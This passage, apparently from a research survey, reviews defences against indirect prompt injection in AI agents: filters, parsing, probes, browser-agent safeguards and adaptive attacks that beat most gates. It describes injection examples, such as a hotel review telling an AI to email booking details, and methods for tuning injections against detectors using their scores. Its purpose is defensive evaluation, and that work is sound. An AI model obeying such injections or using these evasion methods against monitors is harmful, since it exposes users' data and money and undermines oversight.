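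The AgentDyn benchmark tests this problem on a larger scale. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) explain in *PISmith* that AgentDyn's tasks include helpful instructions that are hard to tell from injected ones. In Geng and colleagues' test, DataFilter cut successful attacks on AgentDyn from 40% to 3%, but the agent's task score also fell, from 56% to 25%. On AgentDojo, it raised the task score from 52% to 68%. Good AgentDojo results are therefore weak evidence for a developer whose agent reads manuals, recipes or support tickets.

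### Keeping only the data the agent needs

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a method that picks out the data the agent needs and discards everything else, whether or not it looks suspicious. This applies the idea of an allow-list to pieces of data.

1. The agent decides to call a tool, such as one that looks up a contact.
2. Before the call, the software asks a model which data it expects, in what format and within what limits. To send an email, it needs only an address.
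3. The tool returns the whole contact record, including phone number, notes and comments.
4. The model extracts the expected values and writes "None" for any it cannot find.
5. The agent receives only these values.

An attacker can put any instruction in a free-text field, but can at most get a wrong value through a field that accepts only a price, date or star rating, because those values cannot contain an instruction.

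In this method, though, a model applies the format and has to read the hostile text to do so. Ordinary code that rejected anything except a number would give a stronger guarantee.

Some tasks need free text, such as the body of an email. For these, the software runs a second check by showing the text to a model and watching whether the model tries to call a tool. If it doesn't, the text passes. Otherwise, the software either rejects the text or asks the model to remove the words that triggered the call.

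Yu and colleagues tested both parts together on AgentDojo. The attacks in the table posed as important messages.

| Agent's model | Tasks completed without attack: no defence | Tasks completed without attack: parsing and check | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Attacks that succeeded: parsing and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.5% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
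| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

With the defence, very few attacks succeeded, but two of the three agents failed over 40% of the tasks they could otherwise complete. Even under attack, all three completed more tasks without it.

The second check's drawbacks seem to outweigh its benefits on Qwen. With parsing alone, Qwen completed 63.9% of the tasks and 2.0% of the attacks succeeded. Letting the extracting model also read the whole conversation raised task completion to 72.2% and lowered attack success to 1.2%. The conversation confused the Llama model, however, and its task completion fell from 38.1% to 25.8%.

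### One hotel page and two requests

Suppose a double room costs €120 and the hostile review complains about a cold breakfast and a broken lift, then tells any AI reading it to email the user's booking details to a stranger. The table shows what the agent receives if each method works as intended.

| User's request | DataFilter | Parsing |
|---|---|---|
| "What does a double room cost?" | the page without the hostile sentence | 120 euros |
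| "Summarise the reviews." | the page without the hostile sentence | the text of the reviews, after the check for tool calls |

Parsing is clearly better for finding the room's price. The agent receives only one number in euros, perhaps between 20 and 2,000, and none of the reviews. DataFilter gives the agent all fifty reviews, which it doesn't need for this question, so the user's safety depends on the filter spotting the one injected sentence. Parsing can still fail if the injected review says that the room now costs €60 and the extracting model returns that figure. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a false email address for a doctor that would send the user's payment to an attacker.

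Parsing helps much less with the summary, because the expected data is free text. The second check should detect the request to send an email, since it would make the model call a tool. But it would miss a sentence that only asked for praise of the hotel across the road, because that wouldn't trigger a tool call. DataFilter does look for instructions of every kind, but it might also delete a real guest's useful advice to ask for a room at the back, because it is phrased as a command.

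A developer could narrow the format here too, by extracting only a star rating and a few fixed labels, such as "noisy" or "good breakfast", from each review. The summary would be duller, but an attacker could then use a review only to misreport one guest's stay.

### Attackers who adapt

Wang and colleagues first tested DataFilter against attacks they had written by hand to deceive it, for example by addressing it directly. On AgentDojo, these attacks succeeded in 15.7% of cases without the filter and in none with it. On SEP, the filter cut their success rate from 72.2% to 1.0%.

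An automated attack, in which a strong model kept improving the injection, did far better. It succeeded in 83% of cases on AgentDojo, compared with 100% against an undefended agent and 93% against PromptArmor. Some of the successful injections were presented as a necessary step in the user's task, like the payment order in the bill.

DataFilter did somewhat better in two outside tests but was still easy to beat. In Geng and colleagues' adaptive test, which used the 13 sets of tasks, attacks succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 99% without a defence. Yin and colleagues trained a model to write injections and tested it on the same sets. A single attempt beat DataFilter 49% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 71% of cases, compared with 92% and 100% without a defence.

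*MINE* (2026) reports better results for another filter that cuts out passages. An attack designed with full knowledge of the filter succeeded in 4.8% of cases on one set of texts and 23.2% on a version with longer documents. But the filter's developers designed that attack, and outsiders may find a better one. *PISanitizer* (2025) describes a similar sanitiser. In Geng and colleagues' tests, attacks using a standard template succeeded against it 4% of the time, but 86% of attacks succeeded once the attacker adapted.

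Yu and colleagues used only three fixed attack templates, so their low rates do not show how parsing would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

### Missing facts and leftover fragments

When a filter blocks a whole page, the user at least knows that something went wrong. If it removes only the sentence saying that the hotel's pool is closed until June, the summary will still read well, and neither the agent nor the user will have any sign that something is missing.

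*Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) measures *retention*, the share of harmless characters that survive filtering. Retention is useful for comparing filters, but it counts every character equally. If a filter removes only "€120" from a 20,000-character page, and that was the answer to the user's question, retention is still 99.98%.

It would help to show the agent where text has been removed. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a sanitiser that replaces removed text with a marker or placeholder, so the agent can say that part of the page is missing or look for the missing information elsewhere. With DataFilter, a developer could get much the same effect by comparing the output with the original, which would also reveal any words the filter had invented.

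The opposite error is to cut too little. If a filter deletes a command to pay a new account but leaves the account number, the agent may take it for the hotel's own. A cut that is meant to be precise makes this more likely, and designers have tried several ways to find where an injection ends:

- *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) uses the links between neighbouring sentences to remove the whole injected passage.
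- Rennervate averages each token's score with those of its neighbours, so a harmless-looking word in the middle of an injection tends to go with the rest.
- SPILLWAY removes everything from a sentence that addresses the agent to the end of that tool result. On the hotel page, this would also delete every review after the hostile one.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's behaviour to decide whether to cut anything. After a tool returns something, the software has the agent propose its next action without carrying it out. It then removes the passages that seem to contain instructions and has the agent propose an action again. If the action changes, and a separate test also links those passages to an unwanted action, the software cuts them and lets the agent continue. It also intervenes when the influence of injected text builds up over several steps.

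With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, none of the three kinds of attack tested succeeded. When there was no attack, the agent completed 76.3% of tasks with the defence and 78.4% without it, and the defence intervened wrongly in 2.1% of tasks. It can need four trial runs for each tool result. It would probably leave the carbonara recipe in place, since cooking steps don't change what goes on a shopping list for cookies.

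## Screening in browser agents people use

Researchers used simulated mailboxes, banks and shops to test most of the filters described so far. A *browser agent* works on the live web. It opens pages, clicks and fills in forms in the user's own browser, often on sites where the user is already logged in. On the kettle page, it could read the reviews and then order the kettle with a saved card. Companies that sell browser agents publish some figures on how well the agents resist injections, nearly all from tests the companies ran themselves or arranged with a partner.

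### What Anthropic's agent scans and what follows a flag

Anthropic's browser agent is a Chrome extension that lets Claude operate web pages. According to Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, classifiers scan all untrusted content that enters the model's context. They look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive interface elements. The small text classifiers that Liu tested could not detect instructions inside images, because they take only text as input.

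When a classifier flags something, the software adjusts Claude's behaviour. Anthropic says only that an intervention guides the model. This seems more like a warning than a block. If so, a false alarm does less harm than dropping the page would, but a correct alarm helps only if Claude follows the warning.

By September 2026, Anthropic was also running *probes*, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, in many of its products. They inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a second layer called auto mode, in which another classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions, including actions in the browser. Anthropic's help page for the extension describes a similar check, which has access to the latest screenshot, allows lower-risk actions and blocks anything that looks unsafe.

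Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and the action check independently. The two examine different things, so text that gets past one may well be caught by the other. But EchoLeak is a reason for some caution, because its discoverers got past Microsoft's defenses one at a time.

### Attack success rates since 2025

The table lists Anthropic's published results for browser use. "Safeguards" covers everything added around the model, so it is often more than the classifiers.

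| Model | Test | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First preview, August 2025 | 123 cases from 29 scenarios | off | 23.6% |
| First preview, August 2025 | the same | on | 11.2% |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 100 attempts per environment | on | about 1% |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 148 cases | off | 0.68% |
| Opus 4.8, 2026 | known effective techniques combined | on | under 0.08% |
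| Opus 5, July 2026 | 129 scenarios | apparently on | 0% |

The first pair of figures, 23.6% and 11.2%, comes from *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. The safeguards at that launch included asking the user before risky actions, so the drop can't be credited to screening alone.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with an automated attacker that tried and combined many known techniques, and wrote that a 1% success rate was still a meaningful risk. The Opus 4.8 figure on the help page also comes from a test that combined known techniques.

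*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, reports that attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded in one of 148 cases without any safeguards. The model itself resisted nearly all the attacks in that test, which left almost nothing for a gate to catch.

The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, a result that applies to Anthropic's own software. This is excellent, but the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, assuming the scenarios are a fair sample of attacks.

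The rates in the table fall from 24% to nothing. The direction is surely right, but the tests changed along the way, and that can change a figure a lot. For example, the security company Gray Swan has a benchmark that covers coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. In July 2026, the published rate for Opus 5 on this benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts. The later card for Fable 5.1 lists Opus 5 at 4.8% after the same number of attempts. In between, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports.

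Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% on the enlarged benchmark without any safeguards specific to injection. For the browser test in the same card, Anthropic developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, then tried them on newer models. Some still worked when the additional safeguards were off. An attacker who targeted a newer model directly might find others.

In its September 2026 card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes gains in the cheaper Haiku 5.5 as well. Anthropic's newest models date from November, when it published *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

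### How much the gate adds

Measuring what a gate contributes requires running the same attacks on the same model with the gate on and off. The Fable 5.1 card includes this comparison for coding agents. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. "Scenarios broken" counts the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, probes off | Attempts that succeeded, probes on | Scenarios broken, probes off | Scenarios broken, probes on |
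|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 | 18 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 31 | 20 |
| Opus 5, with reasoning | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 | 11 |
| Opus 5, without reasoning | 3.61% | 0.42% | 29 | 12 |
| Sonnet 5, with reasoning | 0.30% | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5, without reasoning | 0.15% | 0.20% | 4 | 7 |

For Fable 5.1, the probes stopped about 78% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked, but they saved only 13 of the 31 scenarios. The second number matters more against a patient attacker, who needs only one success. The successes must also have clustered in some scenarios, because 22 scenarios held out. If every attempt had an independent 2.05% chance of working, 200 attempts would have broken nearly every scenario.

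The choice of model mattered at least as much as the gate. Sonnet 5 with its probes off resisted more attempts than Opus 5 with its probes on. In Sonnet's last row, attacks succeeded slightly more often with the probes on, but the difference is probably chance, since the two rates amount to about 12 and 16 successes in 8,000 attempts.

Gray Swan trained the attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged, so it could not adjust to the latest ones. The rates therefore make these models look somewhat safer than they would against an attacker that could adapt. The test was harsh in other respects, because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios it was tested on and had 200 tries, which few real attackers could make without being noticed.

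An older result shows that a gate may achieve little when the model itself is weak. VentureBeat reported figures for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, a task close to browsing. With 200 attempts, attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. Two months later, the equivalent figure for Mythos Preview was 0.43%, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a larger drop than any gate in these tests produced.

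### What outsiders can and cannot check

Unlike laboratory tests of downloadable classifiers, company tests measure the classifier, the model and the response to a flag together, on models whose internals outsiders can't access. They can also include product features that affect the results. For example, some requests to Fable 5.1 go to the older Opus 4.8 because a classifier flags them for cyber or biological risks. This happened in roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs on the Gray Swan benchmark, so a figure labelled "Fable 5.1" partly measures Opus 4.8, which users would also get when their requests are flagged. Success rates were about the same whichever model answered.

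The most important omission from these figures is the false-alarm rate. Users would presumably complain if Anthropic's gate flagged a large share of web pages, but a company with millions of page visits could publish the rate. Outsiders also can't rerun the private browser scenarios, inspect the attacks or find out what the thresholds are.

Mistakes are therefore hard for anyone else to spot. Gray Swan found one in its own earlier evaluations, where runs labelled "without thinking" had used the model's reasoning because a default setting had changed. Anthropic disclosed the error and corrected the figures, but readers of the previous cards could not have noticed it.

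### Google's layers and Perplexity's detector

Google described its defences for the Gemini assistant in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and filter them out. The software surrounds the remaining text with reminders for the model to stick to the user's task. It removes suspicious links and outside images from answers, asks the user to confirm certain actions, and notifies the user when it has blocked something. Google also trains the model on attacks.

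*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) describes stricter limits that Google added for the agent in its browser. A separate model checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but none of the page's content, so text on the page can't reach it directly. Other rules restrict which sites the agent may read from or act on during a task. Google uses these limits alongside a classifier that scans pages.

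Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, released its detector and its test set. *BrowseSafe* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned to read the HTML of web pages, and a collection of 14,719 pages with and without injections. Many of the pages contain harmless elements that resemble an injection, so that a detector can't succeed by flagging anything odd. The detector had an F1 of about 0.90 on Perplexity's own test. Across the detectors Perplexity compared, injections in HTML comments were easier to catch than those in visible text such as a footer or a table cell. A review on the kettle page is visible text, so an injection there would be in the harder group.

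The detector was trained on pages built the same way as the test pages, so its score is probably a best case, as with the classifiers Liu tested. But anyone can download the detector and check, which is not true of Anthropic's probes or Google's classifiers.

### A cheap check on everything, a slow check on the rest

Many companies screen in two stages to avoid running a slow judge on every page. A fast detector scores everything and passes only what it flags to a slower check, such as an LLM judge that reads the whole conversation.

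Suppose the slow check takes one second per tool output. Checking a million outputs would take 278 hours of computation. If the slow check runs only on the 2% that the fast detector flags, it would take under six hours.

A false alarm at the first stage adds only a one-second delay, so its threshold can be much lower than that of a gate that blocks text outright. However, the slow check runs only on text the first stage flags, so any attack the first stage misses gets through. If the first stage catches 95% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the pair catches about 90%, fewer than either would alone. The benefit is that the slow check runs less often and there are fewer false alarms. By contrast, either layer in Anthropic's combination of probes and an action check can stop an attack by itself.

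### How a linear probe works

Probes are popular for the first stage because they cost almost nothing to run. As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h values are the hidden state, the w values are the weights, and b is a constant. A standard formula then converts the score to a probability. The model computes the hidden state anyway, so the probe adds only this one sum. The probe needs access to the model's internals, which the company running the model has but its customers usually don't.

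A probe also works slightly later than other gates, because it gives a score only after the model has read the text. The software can still discard the text or run the slow check before the model acts.

Earlier studies found that probes could separate injected from harmless tool outputs with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, October 2026) showed that such scores were possible without looking at the model.

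### What the probes had learned

The usual test uses runs in which an agent was attacked. The moment just after the agent reads the injection is a positive example, and every other moment in those runs is a negative one. The positives therefore differ from the negatives in more than the injection. They tend to come at particular points in the conversation, and the agent has usually just read a longer text.

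Kale and Vishwanath ran six open models on AgentDojo, about 23,000 times each. They first built a baseline from seven numbers, four about the position in the conversation and three about the length of the texts. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it was trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. With only the four position numbers, its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.86.

They then built fairer comparisons, in which everything except the text in one place stayed the same or nearly so. In one task, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker has planted a request for another payment in the bill's file. That moment has several matched versions:

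- The *clean twin* is the same moment in a run with the ordinary bill and no injection.
- The *look-alike* has the same formatting as the attack, but contains a harmless notice that a meeting has moved.
- The *harmless instruction* is a plain sentence to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- The *plain-text attack* is the attacker's request without the formatting.

A good probe should flag only the last of these and the original attack. The table shows the median share that probes flagged across the six models, at the default threshold of 0.5. "Standard" probes had the usual training. "Matched" probes also trained on clean runs, look-alikes and plain-text attacks, but not on the harmless instructions.

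| | Standard, familiar applications | Matched, familiar applications | Standard, new applications | Matched, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probes falsely flagged four out of five moments that contained no injection. They still tended to score an attack above its clean counterpart (AUROC 0.87 in familiar applications), so the scores partly reflected the injection itself, but position and formatting accounted for much of them.

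The two kinds of added example reduced different kinds of false alarm. In familiar applications, adding twins alone cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from elsewhere in the conversation cut them only to 45%. Adding look-alikes alone cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but still left 37% of twins flagged. The matched probes also used a slightly different training method, which explains a little of the improvement. Probes trained with that method on the old data still flagged 59% of twins and 95% of look-alikes.

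### The cost in false alarms

Kale and Vishwanath estimated how much checking a two-stage system would need if 1% of tool outputs carried an attack. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million outputs to the slow check, and the matched probe would send 74,000. At one second per check, these would take about 88 hours and 21 hours respectively. At most 10,000 of the outputs checked would be attacks. On the open web, where injections are far rarer, almost all of the outputs checked would be harmless.

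A stricter threshold hides much of the problem. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of normal outputs in the training applications, both probes needed about 20,000 checks per million. The matched probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the standard probe caught 79%. Most of that gain came from the new training method, which caught 91% when used with the old data but needed about twice as many checks.

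Which probe works better in new applications depends on how the operator sets the threshold. With the threshold from the training applications, the matched probe caught 82% and the standard probe 80%. With a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, the standard probe caught 87% and the matched probe 74%. A company that can record normal traffic before launch might therefore gain little from the matched data, at least if that traffic contains few harmless instructions.

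One filter only counted words and word pairs in the latest tool output. When trained on the matched data, even this filter also caught 87% of attacks in new applications if its threshold was set on their traffic, but only 38% if the threshold was carried over. At the default threshold, it caught none of the plain-text attacks in those applications.

All of this evidence comes from AgentDojo, where injections arrive at predictable moments. Probes trained on real traffic may have learned different shortcuts, or fewer. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the clean-twin test on the probes in its products. The AgentDojo attacks were also fixed, and the attacker never saw the probe's scores.

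Counting the matched probe's misses in new applications overstates the harm they did. For four of the six models, the agent obeyed a much smaller share of the attacks the probe missed than of those it caught. With one of NVIDIA's models, the agent obeyed 1% of the missed attacks and 25% of the caught ones. One possible explanation is that the probe reads the agent's internal state, and an injection that barely affects the agent may leave little trace there.

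## Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The probe study used fixed attacks, as did most of the tests described so far. But an attacker whose first kettle review fails can post another. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker adjusts the text to the particular defence, usually over many tries.

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapt. The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Their attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

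### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

A gate can do well on a fixed test by recognising the few templates in it. With PIGuard in front of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded, but attacks adapted to the system succeeded in 71% of cases.

A gate may also look effective only because the model behind it already resists the attack. The standard attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any gate in front of it would have looked perfect. Adaptive attacks on the same undefended model succeeded in 75% of cases. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) saw the same effect with Claude Haiku 4.5, on which the standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence.

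Ma and colleagues also point to a precedent in image recognition, where many defences held against fixed attacks but broke once researchers adapted the attacks. A 2020 study then broke thirteen more, even though their developers had already run adaptive tests. An adaptive test is more convincing when outsiders run it, though one by the defence's own developers is better than none.

### How the researchers attacked

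Six of the twelve defences screen text. They are three downloadable classifiers (Protect AI, Prompt Guard and PIGuard), Google's commercial filter Model Armor, DataSentinel, and MELON. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. The other six change the prompt or the model's training, and some of them target jailbreaks.

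The researchers attacked the gates in three ways:

- **Automated search.** A language model wrote candidate injections, and the software tried each one on the agent with the gate in place. The writing model then saw earlier attempts and their results, including the gate's verdict and confidence score, and wrote new ones. It had up to 800 tries per case.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Here the researchers trained the writing model itself, rewarding it for attempts that worked. It had 32 sessions of five tries for each case. They used this method on DataSentinel.
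- **People.** About 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them that a defence might be present.

### Results for the gates

For the four filters, the search covered 80 cases from AgentDojo. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's task, so it had to get past the filter and hijack the model behind it.

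| Gate | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Median tries, Gemini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 46 | 39% |

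Nasr and colleagues summarise the Gemini results for Prompt Guard, Model Armor and Protect AI as above 90%, which slightly rounds up two of them. The median number of tries excludes cases in which the search never succeeded.

The effect of each gate is easier to see in the GPT-5 Mini column, because the undefended model did not fail every time. Prompt Guard made no difference there, while PIGuard and Model Armor stopped a good share of the attacks. Protect AI seems to have made things worse, but the researchers had to leave some attack tasks out of its test, so its figure is not quite comparable with the others.

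PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it also cut the agent's completion of ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%, and some of its resistance may come from blocking so much. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would resist attacks even this well if they were tuned to a false-positive rate that users would accept.

The figure for DataSentinel, above 80%, is a different measure, the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task. The attacker had to make a model do one language task, such as spam detection, when the user had asked for another, without setting off the detector. The model did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defence, and DataSentinel missed the attack every time. The winning text that the researchers print redefined the user's task rather than openly replacing it, which is probably why the detecting model still repeated its key. The test covered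 only two tasks and no tools.

On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each case and the search ran only once. But the best participant who attempted all 29 still succeeded on 75%.

### An attacker who can see inside

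Seven months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had beaten each of eight defences more than half the time in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Their attacker was stronger in one respect. It had full access to the internals of both the agent and the defence, so it could calculate which changes to a text would lower a detector's score, while the later study's search had to find them by trial and error.

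Three of the eight were gates. Protect AI's classifier caught 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones aimed at one agent and 10% of those aimed at the other. An LLM judge caught 34% or 72% of the original injections, depending on the model, and almost none of the adapted ones. The third gate flagged text that is unlikely to occur in ordinary language. It caught 65% of attacks that contained computer-generated gibberish, but only 1% once the attacker also had to keep the text readable.

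The tests used 100 cases on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are weak by current standards. Even so, the Llama agent obeyed only 9% of the original injections with no defence, and adaptive attacks raised that to more than 50% whichever defence was used. Zhan and colleagues did not test defences in combination, but expected several detectors together to do better.

### Tests in 2026

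Two later studies gave the attacker less information. Ma and colleagues' attacker did not know which defence it faced. It had six rounds per target and learned only how many times each injection had worked. Yin and colleagues let their attacker see the agent's output and trained it with about 15,000 queries.

| Study | Agent's model | No gate | PIGuard | Other gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 71% | Prompt Guard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90% |
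| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 28.0% | DataFilter 33.4%, Protect AI 15.4% |
| Yin and colleagues, single attempt | Qwen3-4B | 92% | 82% | PromptArmor 92%, Prompt Guard 89%, DataSentinel 52% |

The rows differ in the agent's model, the tasks and the attacker, so we can't attribute the lower rates in the middle row to the missing scores alone. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which resists attacks better than GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard's rate in Ma and colleagues' test was 4.6%. Even so, an attacker with very little feedback got past gates that had completely stopped the standard attack.

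PromptArmor's result is the most surprising, given its near-perfect results on AgentDojo. Here it stopped only attacks that the undefended model would have stopped anyway. A stronger judge might do better. With ten attempts instead of one, Yin and colleagues' attacker beat PIGuard in 92% of cases and DataSentinel in 63%.

Ma and colleagues also found that, with GPT-4o-mini behind PIGuard, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user's request spelled out exactly what to do, and 54.2% when it left the choice of action to the text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". In the second kind of task, an injection can be one more item on the list, so it doesn't need to look like an instruction to an AI and is hard for a filter to detect.

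None of these studies tested Horizon-Labs or Wolf Defender, the two classifiers that did best on agents' tool outputs. They may be harder to beat, but their scores on fixed attacks are not enough to show it.

### Is a beatable gate worth having?

Critics say that a gate with this record gives false assurance. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, concluded that attempts to filter injections "have not proven reliable enough to depend on", and prefers to limit what an agent can do, as in the Agents Rule of Two. The worry makes most sense when applied to operators, because a developer who has seen a 0% attack rate may let an agent read strangers' email and send money in the same session, which they would not have done without the gate.

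Defenders treat gates as one layer among several. A 2026 lecture in the university course Computer Science 161 lists classifiers alongside model training, fixed policies and human approval. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they think detectors have some practical value against unsophisticated attackers. In *Stop letting models grade their own homework*, the security company Lakera makes the bolder claim that LLM judges break under adaptive attack but purpose-built classifiers are reliable. The results above support the claim about judges much better than the claim about classifiers, although none of the classifiers tested was Lakera's own.

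Critics of content detectors prefer newer defences that restrict an agent's actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls their case against detectors strong, but points out that developers also test the newer defences on fixed attacks. Ma and colleagues' adaptive test is an exception. In that test, several of the newer defences resisted attacks much better than the filters did, though some greatly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed.

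**Some gates stop common attacks.** In the table of results for the four filters, PIGuard cut the success rate of a well-known attack from 30% to 0% and Protect AI halved it, but Prompt Guard and Model Armor hardly reduced it. Prompt Guard 2 did much better in Liu's AgentDojo test, so thresholds and templates matter. Many real injections on the web are copies of a few templates, so a gate that reliably caught those would be useful even if a determined attacker could beat it.

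**Gates make attackers try more times.** The median number of tries on Gemini rose from 13 to between 21 and 46. Software working against a private copy of the system can easily make the extra attempts. But if an attacker had to post each attempt as a kettle review, 46 attempts would more than double the number of reviews on the page, and the shop would probably notice.

The contest offers less support for this claim. With Prompt Guard, a larger share of people's submissions succeeded on five of the six models than without it. With Protect AI's classifier, the share rose on four models and stayed at zero on the other two. These results give no sign that either gate slowed people down. They are not good evidence that gates help attackers, though, because each comparison used a single task and participants may have reused what had worked elsewhere.

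**Gates leave evidence of attacks.** An operator could investigate a run of flagged messages from one sender and block the account, perhaps long before the eight-hundredth try. None of these studies tested this, because no defender in them could react. This seems to me the most underrated argument for gates, but someone has to review the alarms, and where attacks are rare, most alarms will be false. An attacker who rehearses elsewhere also leaves no trace until the final attempt.

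### Whether real attackers have this much access

The defenders' last reply is that real attackers rarely get confidence scores and hundreds of tries. In the earlier study, the search against the gates used scores and outputs but no model weights, so Ma and colleagues overstate the attacker's access to the gates when they describe it as full internal access. The attacker still had far more information than the sender of an email normally gets.

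However, an attacker can get all of this from a downloadable gate. Anyone can run Prompt Guard or PIGuard on their own computer, read the exact score for every draft, and send only a version that passes. A commercial filter such as Model Armor is harder to copy, but an attacker may be able to test drafts against it by becoming a customer.

The agent's model is a bigger obstacle. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) took attacks prepared on a small open model and tried them unchanged on others. The attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They relied on strings of near-gibberish tuned to one model, and attacks in plain language may carry over better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues,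 2026) reports that some strategies in a public contest worked across several model families and on 21 of 41 scenarios.

In the same contest, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off. At a 0.5% success rate, 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking, which real attackers usually can't, and the contest tested models rather than gates. But if gated systems behave similarly, halving an outsider's tries would roughly halve the successes.

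### Whether to tell the sender

If senders can see whether the gate blocked their text, an attacker can first find wording that passes and then wording that also works on the model. Ravia worked through Copilot's defences in this way. If senders get no feedback, a failed attempt could mean that the gate blocked the text, the search never retrieved it, or the model didn't act on it.

None of these studies tests the same gate both with its verdict shown to the attacker and with it hidden. The closest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, whose attacker never saw a verdict and still beat PIGuard in 28.0% of cases on the weaker model. The MELON results give a rough idea of how much keeping a defence's design secret helps. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without details of how MELON works and 95% of the time with full details.

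Silence also means that a customer whose honest complaint the gate drops will not know to rephrase it. It seems best to tell the user that something is missing, log the score for the operator, and give the sender the same acknowledgement whatever the verdict. Even then, some systems will reveal the verdict. If the assistant posts its summary in public, for example, anyone who wrote a review can check whether the summary mentions it.
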